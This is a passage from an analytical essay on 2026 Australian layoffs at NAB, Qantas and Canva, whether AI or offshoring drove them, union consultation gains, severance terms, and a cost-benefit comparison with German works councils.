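In October 2026 National Australia Bank (NAB) announced that it would cut up to 2,500 jobs by mid-2027, about 6 per cent of its workforce. It cited "rapid technological change", competition and a harder economy, and said it wanted smaller corporate functions. Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) notes that the announcement did not mention AI. The union says executives refused to confirm whether AI was behind the cuts, but told it that about 180 roles would go to Vietnam and India.

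Eleven days before the announcement, NAB's head of technology and AI, Pete Steel, had told a parliamentary inquiry that the bank had not lost any full-time equivalent employees to AI. His testimony and the announcement can both be true if the cuts correct an overgrown head office or anticipate what AI will do later. Steel did expect workforces to change in size eventually. Because the bank refused to answer, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right, and consultation is supposed to settle such questions.

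NAB's staff gained time and money from the dispute. *Workers force NAB back-off* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, reports that the bank put off forced redundancies until 27 January 2027, extended consultation and agreed to include January's pay rise in severance calculations. For someone on A$120,000 who would otherwise have left on 18 December, the delay is worth about A$13,000. The newspaper openly supports the union, but it also quotes the union's president, Wendy Streets, as saying that "delaying redundancies is not the same as saving jobs". The bank still planned to make all 2,500 cuts.

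Extra time is less valuable if the employer handles it badly. In November an automated email notified more than 400 NAB employees of their acceptance for voluntary redundancy before managers had spoken to them. Information Age's *NAB apologises after email error reveals layoffs early* (2026) reports that the bank apologised and told the union someone had entered a date by mistake.

The airline Qantas was much readier to talk about AI. On 10 November 2026 it said about 850 Australian jobs would go over the coming years under a deal with the consultancy Accenture. Chief executive Vanessa Hudson called the pace of change "unprecedented" and said that "standing still is not an option". But Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, Accenture's teams in India will take over most of the back-office work, and AI and automation will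 transform it later.

*The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The union says the airline had assured it earlier in the year that there were no plans to move jobs offshore. The order of events supports the union's account of the immediate cause of the cuts, though Qantas may sincerely expect AI to do some of the work eventually. The union also complained that the airline could have invested in the technology locally instead (The New Daily, *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs*, 2026).

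Qantas promised retraining and redeployment where possible. Australian law gives the union a chance to argue for more of both, but it doesn't generally forbid outsourcing to save money. In August 2025 a federal court fined Qantas A$90 million for outsourcing more than 1,800 ground-handling jobs in 2020. The outsourcing was illegal because the airline acted partly to prevent workers from bargaining and striking, but they still did not get their jobs back.

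Unions played little part in the November 2026 restructuring at Canva, an Australian design software company. It affected 1,271 people, or 22 per cent of staff, though some would move or change roles rather than leave. Canva had cut its forecast of revenue growth for the year from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. Xinhua's *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026) reports that chief executive Melanie Perkins did not mention AI in her note to staff, but wrote that "new technology" was changing what people expect from Canva's products.

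That leaves several explanations open. Free AI tools now do some of what customers once used Canva for, so AI may have slowed demand. Canva was also combining teams and removing management layers, which it might have done after any bad year. Losing demand to AI could explain why Canva had fewer new customers than it expected, but because revenue was still growing, it could not by itself explain why the company needed fewer people than before. Canva would not tell Information Age how many people would lose their jobs (*Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff*, 2026).

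People who left Canva were to get at least six months' salary, including their legal entitlements. This was generous compared with Australia's legal minimum for redundancy pay, which rises from four weeks' pay after one year of service to 16 weeks' after nine. Canva also faced little union pressure. In May 2025, only about 100 people across Canva and Atlassian had registered with the technology workers' union, Professionals Australia, according to AFR (2025). At WiseTech, where more than 590 employees signed a petition for better terms, the company had agreed to nothing above the legal minimum shortly before it began telling people who would go, Professionals Australia said. As at Google, an employer's choices can matter more for severance than whether its staff have organised.

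### Whether the benefits justify the costs

Most of the Australian disputes ended with better terms. At Westpac, people who left in December 2025 received an extra four weeks' pay after a dispute over 134 branch jobs, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Our Westpac Retail dispute wins extended redeployment, additional months’ pay*. The union's *Bendigo Bank agrees to collaborate on health and safety concerns* reports a longer consultation at Bendigo Bank, which was cutting 145 technology jobs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the union, which publicises its successes more readily than its failures, so the true record is probably weaker.

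Consultation can delay job cuts. The customer support company in the earlier example would save $20,000 a day by replacing 300 people with AI that works, so waiting three months (65 working days) would cost it $1.3 million. If the AI doesn't work, the company wastes $6 million in severance and loses customers. On those figures, the delay is worth its cost if it has at least a 22 per cent chance of preventing the mistake. A company that has tested its system thoroughly would be much less likely to make that mistake, so it would mostly lose money by waiting. CBA reversed its decision in less than a month, and could have avoided the reversal by checking its own call figures first.

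Delay also harms customers and rival firms' workers if a better system would have cut prices or improved service. But consultation doesn't necessarily stop firms from investing. The study of German factories described earlier found that plants with works councils bought no fewer robots than plants without them.

Applicants have the most reason to object, because works councils and unions prefer remedies such as attrition and redeployment, which leave fewer vacancies for outsiders. German councils can also require employers to advertise openings internally. If NAB redeploys 300 people instead of dismissing them, up to 300 applicants may have to look elsewhere. None of the Australian settlements described here seems to include a minimum intake of trainees.

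Employers can also move work to countries with weaker rules. CBA had more than 6,800 employees in India by October 2025, and NAB, Qantas and Commerzbank all planned to move more work abroad. Consultation probably explains little of this in Australia. If a back-office job costs A$110,000 a year in Sydney and A$40,000 in India, an extra four weeks' severance adds about A$8,500 to the cost of moving it. The employer recovers that in just over six weeks, so the duty to consult would neither cause the move nor prevent it.

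Job cuts in Germany cost enough to affect whether a company makes them. At Commerzbank's cost of €180,000 per job cut, a company that saved €50,000 a year by moving an existing position to Poland would need more than three and a half years to recover the money. This expense protects the person who holds the job, but it also gives the company a reason to create its next position in Poland, where a future cut would probably be cheaper.
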